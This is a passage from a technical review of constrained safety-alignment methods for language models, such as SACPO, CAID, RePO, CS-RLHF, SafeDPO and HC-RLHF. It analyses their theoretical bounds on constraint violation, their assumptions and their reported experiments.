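The online version, O-PD-IPO, has the most favourable numbers. On a similar problem with 300 prompt-response pairs and 5,000 rounds, its bound is about 1.1 before constants, while the largest possible violation is 0.55. It needs the number of rounds to exceed P rather than P².

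### Experiments with language models

Wei and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the Safe RLHF comparisons and scored them with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models. The table gives some results for two of them. Harmlessness is the average cost with its sign reversed, and SafeDPO is another variant of DPO.

| Method | Llama3-8B: harmlessness | Helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B: harmlessness | Helpfulness |
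|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.92 | −5.27 | 3.19 | −0.18 |
| SACPO | −0.22 | −1.39 | 6.83 | 2.29 |
| SafeDPO | 12.97 | 1.11 | 8.06 | 0.77 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1.5 | 8.87 | 3.49 | 6.71 | 3.31 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.63 | 2.65 | 8.33 | 1.73 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.07 | 6.20 | 17.11 | 3.19 |

PD-IPO did very well on both models. Comparing PD-DPO with SACPO is less informative, because at a fixed λ they minimise the same loss. SACPO's settings correspond to λ = 4, so in theory it should have been the safest of the three, but on Llama3-8B it ended up less safe than the starting model. This is probably because its batches were four times as large, so it made about a quarter as many updates in the single epoch of training. Each result comes from only one training run.

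The one-shot method did poorly in the same tests, with a harmlessness of 0.49 on Llama3-8B. But the tests left out the step that distinguishes the method, its calculation of λ. Wei and colleagues couldn't reproduce that calculation from the released code, so they used a fixed value of 3.2 for every model.

Wei and colleagues fairly criticise SACPO's theorem for depending on the error in λ, which can be unbounded and appears inside an exponential. They list only Bradley-Terry and Slater's condition as assumptions of their own theorem for PD-DPO, but it also needs known limits on the scores, exact training in every round and several independent labels per response. Their experiments with language models used a single label per response and either a fixed λ or 20 training steps with a changing λ, starting from the model trained at λ = 2.

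With one label, the estimated cost of a response can only be C or −C, whatever its true cost. This may be why the thresholds in the experiments correspond poorly to the measured costs. When Wei and colleagues set the threshold to 1.2 for Alpaca-7B, the average cost according to the Safe RLHF cost model was −10.1. Raising the threshold to 1.4 increased the average cost to −0.8. A developer could use the threshold to adjust how cautious the model is, but couldn't tell from it how harmful the model's responses would be.

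## From the ideal policy to the trained network

The theorems for SACPO and one-shot alignment apply to the policy that exactly maximises the learned score among all possible distributions over responses. But a developer deploys a neural network, which can represent only some of those distributions.

### Why weights are harder than distributions

For a model that gives a single response, averaging the response probabilities of two policies gives a third policy, which makes the ideal problem convex. A network may have no weights that produce this average, so strong duality can fail.

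The two-action example, with a threshold of 0.5 and no KL penalty, has a duality gap if the weights can produce only three policies, which pick A with probability 0, 0.4 and 1. The best policy that meets the constraint earns 0.4. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 0.5 for all three policies, and every other λ gives a higher maximum. The minimum of the dual function is therefore 0.5, so the gap is 0.1.

The gap arises because only one network can be used. Tossing a coin between the first and third policies would score 0.5 and meet the constraint. More generally, when some network satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the minimum of the dual function equals the score of the best random mixture of networks.

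Even without a gap, the right λ for the ideal policy can be wrong for the network. In the earlier example where half of the prompts are harmless and the threshold is 0.1, λ* is 1.14, and the ideal policy picks A far more often on the harmless prompts than on the others. A network that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart must pick A with the same probability on both. Trained at λ = 1.14, it picks A 99% of the time and violates the constraint by 0.39. The right λ for this network is 2.28.

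### Fitting the multiplier to the network

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, propose to find the network's own multiplier by repeated training. Their method, Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), starts from the λ that one-shot alignment computes and then alternates between two steps:

1. Train the network at the current λ. CAID simulates comparisons between pairs of responses, using r − λc as the score in the Bradley-Terry model, and runs ordinary DPO on them.
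2. Sample responses from the trained network, measure their average cost, and raise λ if it is too high or lower it if there is room to spare.

The dual function is convex in λ even when training the network isn't a convex problem, so the search for λ is well behaved if each round of training finds the best network. In the example with indistinguishable prompts, CAID would find λ = 2.28, where the best network is unique and meets the constraint exactly. If several networks tie for best, as in the example with three policies, some may violate the constraint.

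### The parametrisation gap

In the theorems, the parametrisation gap ν measures how closely the network can match any policy. For every possible policy, there must be a single setting of the weights that meets two conditions on every prompt. The absolute differences between the network's response probabilities and the policy's must add up to at most ν, and their KL divergences from the reference model must differ by at most ν.

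Let M be the largest size of any reward, or of any difference between a response's cost and the threshold. With one constraint, Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap is at most

(M + β + Mλ_ν) ν,

where λ_ν is the ideal multiplier for a threshold tightened by Mν.

The argument starts from the best ideal policy for the tightened threshold. Some network is within ν of it, so the network's expected cost is at most Mν higher and meets the original threshold. Its reward is lower by at most Mν, and its KL penalty is higher by at most βν. Tightening the threshold lowers the optimal value of the objective by at most λ_ν Mν. The theorem also requires some network to have slack of more than Mν, so that the tightened problem is still feasible.

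The network's multiplier λ_net may be further off, because its distance from λ* grows with the square root of ν:

|λ_net − λ*| ≤ √(2(M + β + Mλ_net) ν/μ).

Here μ is the curvature of the ideal dual function, which is the average variance of the cost under the ideal policy, divided by β. If that function is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in its values can move the minimum a long way. (Strictly, μ should be the lowest curvature anywhere between the two multipliers, which can be smaller than the value at λ* that the paper uses.)

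Neither result directly limits the violation. For that, consider the best network at λ*, which is what one-shot alignment tries to train. Some network is within ν of the ideal policy, so the best one's score falls short of the ideal score by at most (M + β + Mλ*)ν. By the identity for reweighted reference models, this shortfall is exactly β times the network's KL divergence from the ideal policy. Pinsker's inequality turns that into a limit on the difference in cost:

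**V ≤ M √(2(M + β + Mλ*) ν/β).**

The paper's version replaces M²/β with L, the largest curvature of the dual function, which is never greater. For the network at λ_net, which CAID looks for, the error in the multiplier adds to the bound, giving

V ≤ 2 √((L + L²/μ)(M + β + Mλ_net) ν).

The table applies these results to the two-action example with β = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.1, where no violation can exceed 0.9. It uses 1.22 for every multiplier.

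| ν | Duality gap | Error in λ | Violation at λ* | Violation at λ_net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The bound is about three times worse for the method that adjusts λ to the network, even though the adjustment is meant to reduce violation. This is because the proof measures how far the network's cost is from the ideal policy's and treats the change in λ as an additional error. It does not use the fact that CAID keeps changing λ until the measured violation disappears.

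### Can ν be small?

Zhang and colleagues say a small ν is reasonable because large transformers can approximate any well-behaved function from sequences to sequences, as Yun and colleagues proved in 2020, and because developers design aligned models to stay close to the reference model.

The first reason shows that some sufficiently large network has a small ν, but a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights does not. Its weights have at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. If two policies each give one fixed response to every prompt and disagree on some prompt, their probabilities there differ by a total of 2, so no setting can be within ν of both when ν is below 1. A ν below 1 therefore requires at least as many settings as there are such policies. With 10⁴⁴⁷ possible responses, the policies outnumber the settings once there are about 75 million prompts, and a vocabulary of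 30,000 tokens allows 900 million prompts of just two tokens. For this network, ν is therefore at least 1. The theorem's slack condition then fails, because it requires slack of more than Mν and no policy can have slack of more than M.

The second reason is better, because the proofs need a close network only for the reweighted reference models at λ*, λ_net and λ_ν, not for policies that assign an arbitrary string to every prompt. If ν covered only those three models, it could be far smaller, but it would still have to be tiny. The cost model in the experiments gives some responses scores beyond ±20, so M is at least 20, and with β = 0.1 the bound in bold is at least 400√ν. Limiting the violation to 1 would require a ν of about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

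No experiment can measure the original ν, since that would mean finding the best weights for every policy. The shortfall in score at a given λ is easier to estimate, because it requires only samples from the reference model and the trained network. But a developer who can sample from the trained network can also estimate the violation directly by averaging the learned costs of its responses. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why training might work than for certifying a model.

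*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applies the same duality-gap theorem to models that turn questions into database queries. Its constraints require, for example, that at least 95% of the generated queries run without error. The paper bounds the duality gap but not the trained model's constraint violation. Its definition of ν also lets the network's weights depend on the prompt. A small ν is much easier to achieve under this definition, but it isn't enough for the theorem, because one network has to answer every prompt. ν can then be zero while a duality gap remains.

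### How closely trained models met the constraint

Zhang and colleagues compared CAID with one-shot alignment on Alpaca-7B. Each method was required to lower the average cost by a given amount from the starting model's level. Both used β = 0.1 and four passes over the training data. CAID updated λ between passes, using 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. The table gives the measured reductions in cost on test prompts, with 95% intervals, and the gains in helpfulness.

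| Required reduction | One-shot | CAID | Helpfulness gain, one-shot | Helpfulness gain, CAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 8.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.9 | 8.6 |
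| 8 | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 4.3 | 6.9 |

CAID reached the required reduction in six of the seven cases, while one-shot alignment reached it in two. The average absolute difference from the target was 0.74 for CAID and 1.52 for one-shot alignment, and CAID was more helpful in all seven cases. However, CAID's whole interval lies above the requirement in only three cases. Its results for 3 and 4 are also identical to three decimal places, so they probably come from the same model or a copying error.

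The one-shot results show that the ideal λ can be far off in practice, with violations of up to 2.7. When Huang and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same β, the measured reductions were close to their predictions. The weights can therefore evidently produce policies with about the right cost, so their limits don't explain all of the error. Incomplete training probably caused at least part of it. CAID corrects for that too, since it responds to the measured cost whatever the reason for the error.

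In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues set requirements for both harmlessness and humour on a LLaMA2-7B model. They report that the models generally satisfied both, but the average scores met both targets in 7 of the 14 combinations. Most of the misses were small, but with targets of 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour, the model scored only 0.18 and 0.94.

Training each model took about six hours, of which two and a half went on the extra sampling and scoring.

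### Whether the deployed weights settle

The theorems about ν assume that training finds the best network at each λ. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version with noisy cost estimates and imperfect training. They show that the best multiplier found so far eventually comes close to optimal, with an error that depends on the step size and how imperfect the training is. But their violation bound applies to the best network at that multiplier, which may not be the network that training produced.

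Li and colleagues deal with the last iterate directly. Their optimistic primal-dual method, published in February 2026, is meant to stop the oscillation of ordinary primal-dual training. Each round starts by predicting the next policy and the next λ. The method then returns to the round's starting point and updates the policy using the predicted λ, and λ using the predicted policy. In their language-model experiments, this becomes a correction to the λ step. If the measured violation has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, λ is updated as if the violation had already fallen to 0.1, which extends the trend by one step.

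For ideal policies, they prove that after t rounds

KL(π*‖πₜ) + (λ* − λₜ)² ≤ constant × ρᵗ⁻¹, with ρ < 1.

The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response some probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the current policy's violation after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as ρ to the power t/2. If ρ were 0.99, for example, the bound would halve about every 140 rounds. The result doesn't rely on averaging, so it covers the policy that the developer would deploy. However, each update has to reweight every possible response exactly.

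The guarantee is weaker for networks. The last policy is within some distance of the best one the network can express, and the bound on that distance depends on the error ε in each update of the weights. One term in the bound is proportional to ε/p_min², where p_min is the smallest probability of any response. With 10⁴⁴⁷ possible responses, p_min is at most 10⁻⁴⁴⁷, so ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁸⁹⁴ for this term to be small.

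The proof also treats the set of policies that the network can express as convex, though the paper assumes only that the set of allowed weights is. For example, a network with a single weight w might pick A with log-odds w on one prompt and 2w on another. At w = 0 it picks A half the time on both, and at w = 2 it picks A 88% of the time on the first and 98% on the second. The average of these two policies picks A 69% of the time on the first prompt and 74% on the second. But a weight that gives 69% on the first prompt gives 83% on the second, so the network can't express the average. The set of policies it can express is therefore not convex, even though the set of all possible policies is.

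Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-action problem in which β is 0.05 and the constraint limits action A to 30%. With step sizes of 0.6, only the optimistic method converges. The ordinary method would also converge near the solution with both step sizes below about 0.24, by the same calculation that gave the earlier example's limit of 4β. The optimistic method's advantage here is that it tolerates larger steps.

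The same applies to their test on Alpaca-7B, where they deliberately chose step sizes that make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version ended with better average scores for both helpfulness and safety. The theorem doesn't cover this version because only the update of λ was optimistic, while the policy update was standard proximal policy optimization.

### Comparisons instead of a cost model

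In their April 2026 analysis of continuing conversations, Liu and colleagues remove the learned reward and cost models. For every state and action, their main algorithm samples pairs of conversations from that state, one starting with that action and the other with an action chosen by the current policy. M people compare each pair, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The algorithm converts the share who prefer the first conversation into a difference in scores, which it uses to update the policy. As in Safe RLHF, separate harm labels set the level of the cost, which determines how λ changes.

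After T rounds, the violation of the average over all rounds is, in expectation, at most a constant times

1/√T + L√(log M/M) + γᴴ/(1 − γ).

The first term comes from the limited number of rounds, the second from the limited number of judgements, and the third from cutting off each conversation after H steps. L now measures how much an error in the estimated preference rate changes the estimated score.

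In their simulation, γ is 0.9 and H is 80, so the third term is only 0.002. The total scores of two conversations can differ by up to 10, which makes L about 22,000 under the Bradley-Terry model. With 256 people per comparison, the second term is about 3,200, although no violation can exceed 10. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take more than a trillion people. The measured violation depended far less on the number of people, and fell about equally fast with 16, 64 or 256.

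A second algorithm needs fewer comparisons per round. It shifts all the policy's parameters in a random direction, and people compare conversations from before and after the shift. The first term becomes d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of state-action pairs. The simulation had 10 states and 4 actions, so d is 40, and reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 26 billion rounds.

Besides Slater's condition, both theorems assume that the algorithm is given the exact function that converts scores into preferences, and that the policy can store separate probabilities for every state. Such a policy has no parametrisation gap, so the theorems do not address the gap that networks create. Liu and colleagues leave neural policies and tests on real language models to future work.

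### What a mixture would require

Their guarantee, like the one for PD-DPO, covers an average over training rounds. To get it, a developer would have to store the network from every round and draw one at random, as Lu and colleagues pointed out for CMDPs. A chatbot would have to use the same network for a whole conversation, because drawing a new one for each reply would create a different policy. That policy's cost can be higher than the average, as with the robot arm that combined two safe policies into an unsafe one.

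Storage needn't be a serious obstacle. A thousand full copies of a 7-billion-weight model need 14 terabytes, but if training changes only a small add-on of 5 million weights, a thousand add-ons fit into 10 gigabytes. Testing is harder, because users would interact with a thousand different models, some of which may be well above the threshold. The developer can't merge the models by averaging their weights, because that generally gives a different policy from the mixture. Training one network to imitate the mixture could work, but that network might not be able to express it, which would bring back the parametrisation gap.

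The developer could also pick a single network from the training run. At least one of them has a cost no higher than the average, but it may not be useful. In the primal-dual run with two actions and 1,000 rounds, 490 policies met the constraint, and all of them always picked B and earned no reward. If the developer instead picks the most helpful network whose measured cost is below the threshold, the choice will favour networks whose measured cost was too low by chance, so the final check needs a fresh set of prompts.

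## Guarantees stronger than an average

A network can meet its constraint exactly and still give harmful responses. For example, the chatbot that caused serious harm on 10% of prompts had a violation of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation", because the safe responses compensate for the unsafe ones.

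Low-cost responses also offset high-cost ones in trained models. Peng and colleagues scored the first-round Safe RLHF model with the cost model that had guided its training. Its average cost was −12.50, far below the threshold of 0, but 9.4% of its responses scored above 0.

### Penalising the excess of each response

Their alternative, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces each response's cost with its excess over the threshold, max{0, c(x, y) − d}, and requires the expected excess to be zero. The excess is never negative, so a safe response can't make up for an unsafe one. For the chatbot with costs of −1 and 9, the expected excess is 0.9, even though the average cost is 0.

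Peng and colleagues note that strict constraints don't necessarily satisfy Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint with slack. A constraint that limits the expected excess to zero never meets this condition, because no policy can have an expected excess below zero. The upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier therefore no longer applies, so RePO uses a penalty weight λ that only increases. Peng and colleagues prove that the strict problem is equivalent to a penalised one in which λ can grow without limit, because as λ grows, any policy with expected excess gets an arbitrarily bad score, while the scores of other policies don't change.

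The theorem doesn't cover a finite λ, and with a KL penalty no finite λ is enough. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λ × excess)/β),

which is positive for every response that the reference model could give. Responses far above the threshold become extremely rare, but those just above it may not. With β = 0.05 and λ = 15, an excess of 1 multiplies a response's probability by e⁻³⁰⁰, but an excess of 0.01 multiplies it by only 0.05, and an extra reward of 0.15 would cancel that.

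RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for both helpfulness and lower cost. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B. RePO also limits the penalty by dividing the objective for unsafe responses by 1 + λ, which keeps the weight on their cost below 1 however large λ becomes. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues scaled rewards by 0.1 and costs by 1, so the cost of unsafe responses always counts less than ten times as much as the reward of safe ones. The algorithm therefore never applies the unlimited penalty in the theorem.

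The update also compares an unsafe response's cost with the cost a second network predicts for that prompt. The cost part of the update therefore makes an unsafe response more likely if it is less harmful than predicted.

The table shows the results. The cost model scored responses to Safe RLHF test prompts, and GPT-4 judged responses to about 500 prompts, mostly from other datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
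|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method in every comparison, and both models ended up slightly more helpful than they started, according to the reward model. The aim was for every response to be safe, but GPT-4 still judged 28% of the best model's responses unsafe. RePO constrains the cost model's score, so errors in that score probably explain part of the gap, and the different prompts may explain the rest.

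Peng and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a training experiment. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training, about a third of each batch was still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few responses in each batch of 128 with RePO.

### A fixed penalty and its bound

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the penalty weight constant. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

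R(π) − P V(π),

where P is the weight and V(π) = max{0, C(π) − d} is the usual violation. Let π̂ be the best policy for this objective, and let π_s be any policy that meets the constraint. π_s has no violation, so its score is just R(π_s), and π̂ scores at least as well:

R(π̂) − P V(π̂) ≥ R(π_s).

Rearranging gives

**V(π̂) ≤ (R(π̂) − R(π_s))/P ≤ (reward range)/P.**

If rewards span a range of 10 and P = 1,000, the violation is at most 0.01. The proof needs only one policy that meets the constraint, even if only with equality, and doesn't use Slater's condition or strong duality. The first inequality also shows that π̂ earns at least R*, since π_s can be the best policy that meets the constraint.

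The published theorem uses the largest absolute reward instead of the range of rewards, which can make the bound too small. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the threshold, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and exceeds the threshold by 0.15. With P = 10, the unsafe action scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, higher than the safe action's −1, so the best policy always takes it and has a violation of 0.15. This is more than the published bound of 1/10 = 0.1 but within the corrected bound of 2/10 = 0.2, which uses the range.

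This argument avoids several difficulties in the earlier theorems. It compares π̂ with only one other policy, so it still holds when both must be networks of a given size, and the bound has no term for the parametrisation gap. If training ends with a score η below the best possible, the bound becomes (range + η)/P. With a KL penalty, the numerator also includes β times the KL divergence of π_s, which was 0.46 for the refusing policy considered earlier.

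When the constraint has slack, a moderate penalty weight P can remove the violation entirely. By strong duality, no policy π has a reward above R* + λ*V(π), so if P is larger than λ*, the penalty for any violation exceeds the reward it adds. In the two-action example, λ* = 1, so P = 1.1 is enough.

A very large P is safe in theory but hard to train with. Let p be the probability of picking A in the two-action example. With P = 1,000, the objective has a slope of 1 until p reaches 0.5 and a slope of -999 after that. With a step size of 0.001, p climbs to just above 0.5, drops to 0 in one update, and takes 500 updates to climb back. The policy is almost always safe but earns about half of the available reward.

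Pandit and colleagues found a similar trade-off. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all the responses they tested scored as safe, but helpfulness fell considerably. Their costs lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, so no violation can exceed 0.5. At a weight of 30, the bound is therefore informative only if the reward range is below 15.

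CS-RLHF penalises the average cost for exceeding the threshold, not each response, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones (safety compensation). Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle. But the same proof works for RePO's penalty, which applies to each response's excess, if some policy always gives safe responses. With a reward range of 10 and a penalty weight of P = 1,000, the expected excess is at most 0.01. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of responses then exceed the threshold by 1 or more. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require P = 10 million.

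A second version of CS-RLHF gives a guarantee for individual responses. It generates N candidates for each prompt and returns the one with the highest value of r − P max{0, c − d}. If at least one candidate is within the threshold, the chosen response exceeds it by at most (reward range)/P, by the same argument. This condition matters most on jailbreak prompts. If the model responds safely to one only 1% of the time, the chance that ten candidates include a safe response is below 10%. In a test with N = 10 and 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

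All of these bounds apply to the cost model's score. The cost model in CS-RLHF is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had checked and labelled safe or unsafe. It scored 898 of 1,000 responses from the CS-RLHF model as safe. Human experts judged 56 of those 898, or 6%, to be unsafe, and a larger P can't correct these errors.

Changing the cost model also improved safety more than changing the penalty did. In another human evaluation, 64.0% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe. This rose to 70.3% with only the penalty changed, 75.3% with only the cost model changed, and 93.6% with both changed.

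The comparison with Safe RLHF's cost model looks doubtful, however. According to Pandit and colleagues, that cost model rated only 9.4% of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model as safe, while Peng and colleagues got 90.6%. Harder prompts can't fully explain the difference, because the cost model also rated as unsafe 422 of 466 responses labelled safe in Safe RLHF's own test data. The two groups may have converted its scores into verdicts differently.

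### Giving unsafe responses zero probability

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) starts from the strict constraint and assigns every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best policy is then the usual π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), restricted to safe responses and rescaled to sum to 1.

Their main assumption, one of those they call mild, is that for every prompt the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some q > 0. This is plausible, since a language model gives almost any refusal some probability, but q may be tiny. The proof approaches the strict constraint through a finite penalty F on every unsafe response. The formula for the best policy shows how large F has to be:

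(probability of an unsafe response)/(probability of a safe one) ≤ ((1 − q)/q) exp((reward range − F)/β).

With q = 0.01, a reward range of 10, β = 0.1 and F = 12, the ratio is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. A flat penalty works better here than RePO's proportional one because it applies in full even to a response barely over the threshold.

SafeDPO needs no reward or cost model. It takes ordinary helpfulness comparisons in which people have also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and edits them before running direct preference optimization:

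1. If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that the safe one counts as preferred.
3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Kim and colleagues prove that this gives the same training objective as using comparisons from judges who always prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. With an optional margin, training separates safe from unsafe responses faster. The margin doesn't change the optimum, where the ratio of a safe response's probability to an unsafe one's is already infinite.

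Discarding pairs from a finite dataset loses information. Training on the remaining pairs does not directly lower the probability of an unsafe response that appears only in discarded ones. Improvement matters most on prompts that the reference model rarely answers safely. If it answers a prompt safely 1% of the time, about 98% of randomly drawn pairs for that prompt contain two unsafe responses.

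Training can also only approach the optimum that the theorem describes, because a standard network assigns every token a positive probability. Every possible response therefore keeps some probability, however small.

Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters with SafeDPO and report much better safety with competitive helpfulness. SafeDPO also lowered the average cost in tests by Wei and colleagues, but an average doesn't show how many responses were still unsafe. SafeDPO's guarantee is more closely tied to actual harm than RePO's because it relies on human labels instead of a learned score. But people labelled only the responses in the dataset, so the network has to generalise to all the others.

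### Testing the finished model

A developer can avoid all assumptions about training by testing the trained network on new prompts. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, made this kind of check part of the definition of a learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

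Pr(g(result) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is a measure of undesirable behaviour chosen by the user and the probability is over the random data. They settle for high probability because, in general, no algorithm can guarantee that undesirable behaviour never occurs.

The medical example simulates insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with g defined as the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. A standard algorithm often chose treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. The framework doesn't address harms that the user never thought to measure.

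*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this idea to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains a model on the rest, requiring the average cost plus a safety margin to be below the threshold. It then scores the trained model's responses to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If this bound is above the threshold, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

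By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF releases a model that violates the constraint is at most δ. This can happen only if the confidence bound is below the true average, which has a probability of at most δ. The result doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it needs no slack, linear features or coverage, and it applies to the network that users will get.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple confidence bound for n independent prompts with costs between a and b:

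average cost ≤ measured average + (b − a) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 prompts, costs between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2 × √(3.0/20,000), or about 0.025. A model passes at a threshold of 0 if its measured average is −0.025 or lower. If costs ranged from −20 to 20, the last term would be about 0.5. The prompts must be independent, so a hundred questions reworded a hundred times each would not count as 10,000 prompts.

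HC-RLHF itself uses Student's t-test, which replaces the full range with the measured spread and usually gives a smaller margin. However, the test assumes that the measured average follows a normal distribution, and this can be badly wrong when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a model's responses normally have a cost of −0.1, but one in 5,000 has a cost of 1,000. The true average is about +0.1, so the model is unsafe. A test with 4,000 prompts has a 45% chance of including no severe case. If it includes none, every measured cost is −0.1 and the model passes, although δ was supposed to limit the chance of such an error to 10%. Hoeffding's margin would be about 17, so the model would fail.

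A released model isn't necessarily safe with probability 1 − δ. If training produced only unsafe models, at most a fraction δ of them would pass the test, but every released model would be unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. With δ = 0.05, a developer who keeps retraining and testing on fresh prompts could have up to a 64% chance of releasing an unsafe model within 20 attempts. Dividing δ by 20 keeps that chance at or below 5% and raises Hoeffding's margin only from 0.025 to 0.035.

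In the main experiment on the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a larger set of held-out data. This agrees with the theorem, but a method with a 9.5% failure rate would still succeed 30 times in a row about 5% of the time. Because the safety test never rejected a model, these runs also don't show how well it catches unsafe ones. In a second experiment, with Llama3.2-3B, 4,000 test prompts and one run per threshold, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12.

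HC-RLHF's guarantee concerns the cost model's average score, but the meaning of the threshold for that score is unclear. HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons, which don't fix the zero point of the scale, so adding an arbitrary constant to every score could turn a pass into a failure.

### Counting harmful responses

A held-out test can measure true harm if people judge the responses. Suppose they read 10,000 independent responses and find none that is harmful. If the true rate were 0.0003, the chance of this result would be

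(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

With 95% confidence, the rate of harmful responses is therefore at most about 0.0003, which still allows 300 in a million. A bound of one in a million would require about 3 million responses without a failure. Reading them at one minute each would take 50,000 hours.

This count is much more informative about rare harm than a test of the average. If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one −1, raising the harmful share from 0% to 1% changes the average by only 0.02, less than the margin of 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality is also unsuitable when there are zero failures, because it gives an upper bound of 0.012 on the failure rate, about 40 times the exact bound.

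Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they independently miss half of all harmful responses, finding none in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate of 0.0006. The result also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

### Tracking a budget while the model writes

Ji and colleagues control what a model writes without changing its weights. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a budget d for its total cost and adds the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, a budget of 10 falls to 7 after a passage that costs 3, and to 2 after another that costs 5. Once the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty.

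The costs must not be negative, because otherwise a harmless passage could restore budget used up by a harmful one. Ji and colleagues consider this a natural assumption, but the Safe RLHF cost model they used in their experiments can give negative scores, which would have to be set to zero.

If the best policy for the penalised problem has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget almost surely (with probability one), because any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite. When the policy gives only one response and the cost function is known, the exact solution is to pick the most helpful response within the budget. A finite penalty would also work if it were larger than the gap between the highest and lowest helpfulness scores.

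There are too many possible responses to score them all, so InferenceGuard looks for that response with beam search. It generates several possible continuations, keeps the most promising ones and extends them. A small network called a critic uses the language model's internal state to predict whether each partial response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled responses per training prompt.

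A second theorem shows that the best policy based on the internal state is as good as the best one based on the text. It assumes that the internal state determines all future costs, and it doesn't show that the trained critic predicts those costs correctly. The critic may discard a partial response that would have turned out safe, or the search may never generate a safe one. Neither theorem bounds the probability of these failures.

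In the experiments on Safe RLHF test prompts, Alpaca-7B's responses stayed within a budget of 10 for 91.04% of prompts. Responses from Beaver-v3, a model already trained for safety, did so for 100%. Alpaca's failure rate of about 9% is far from the zero probability of failure that an almost-sure guarantee requires. If the Beaver result covers all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.09% at 95% confidence.

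The budget of 10 may also be too high. On the scale of the Safe RLHF cost model, an annotator would call a response that scores 10 harmful more than 99.99% of the time. If a single passage can use up the entire budget, a clearly harmful response can pass the test.

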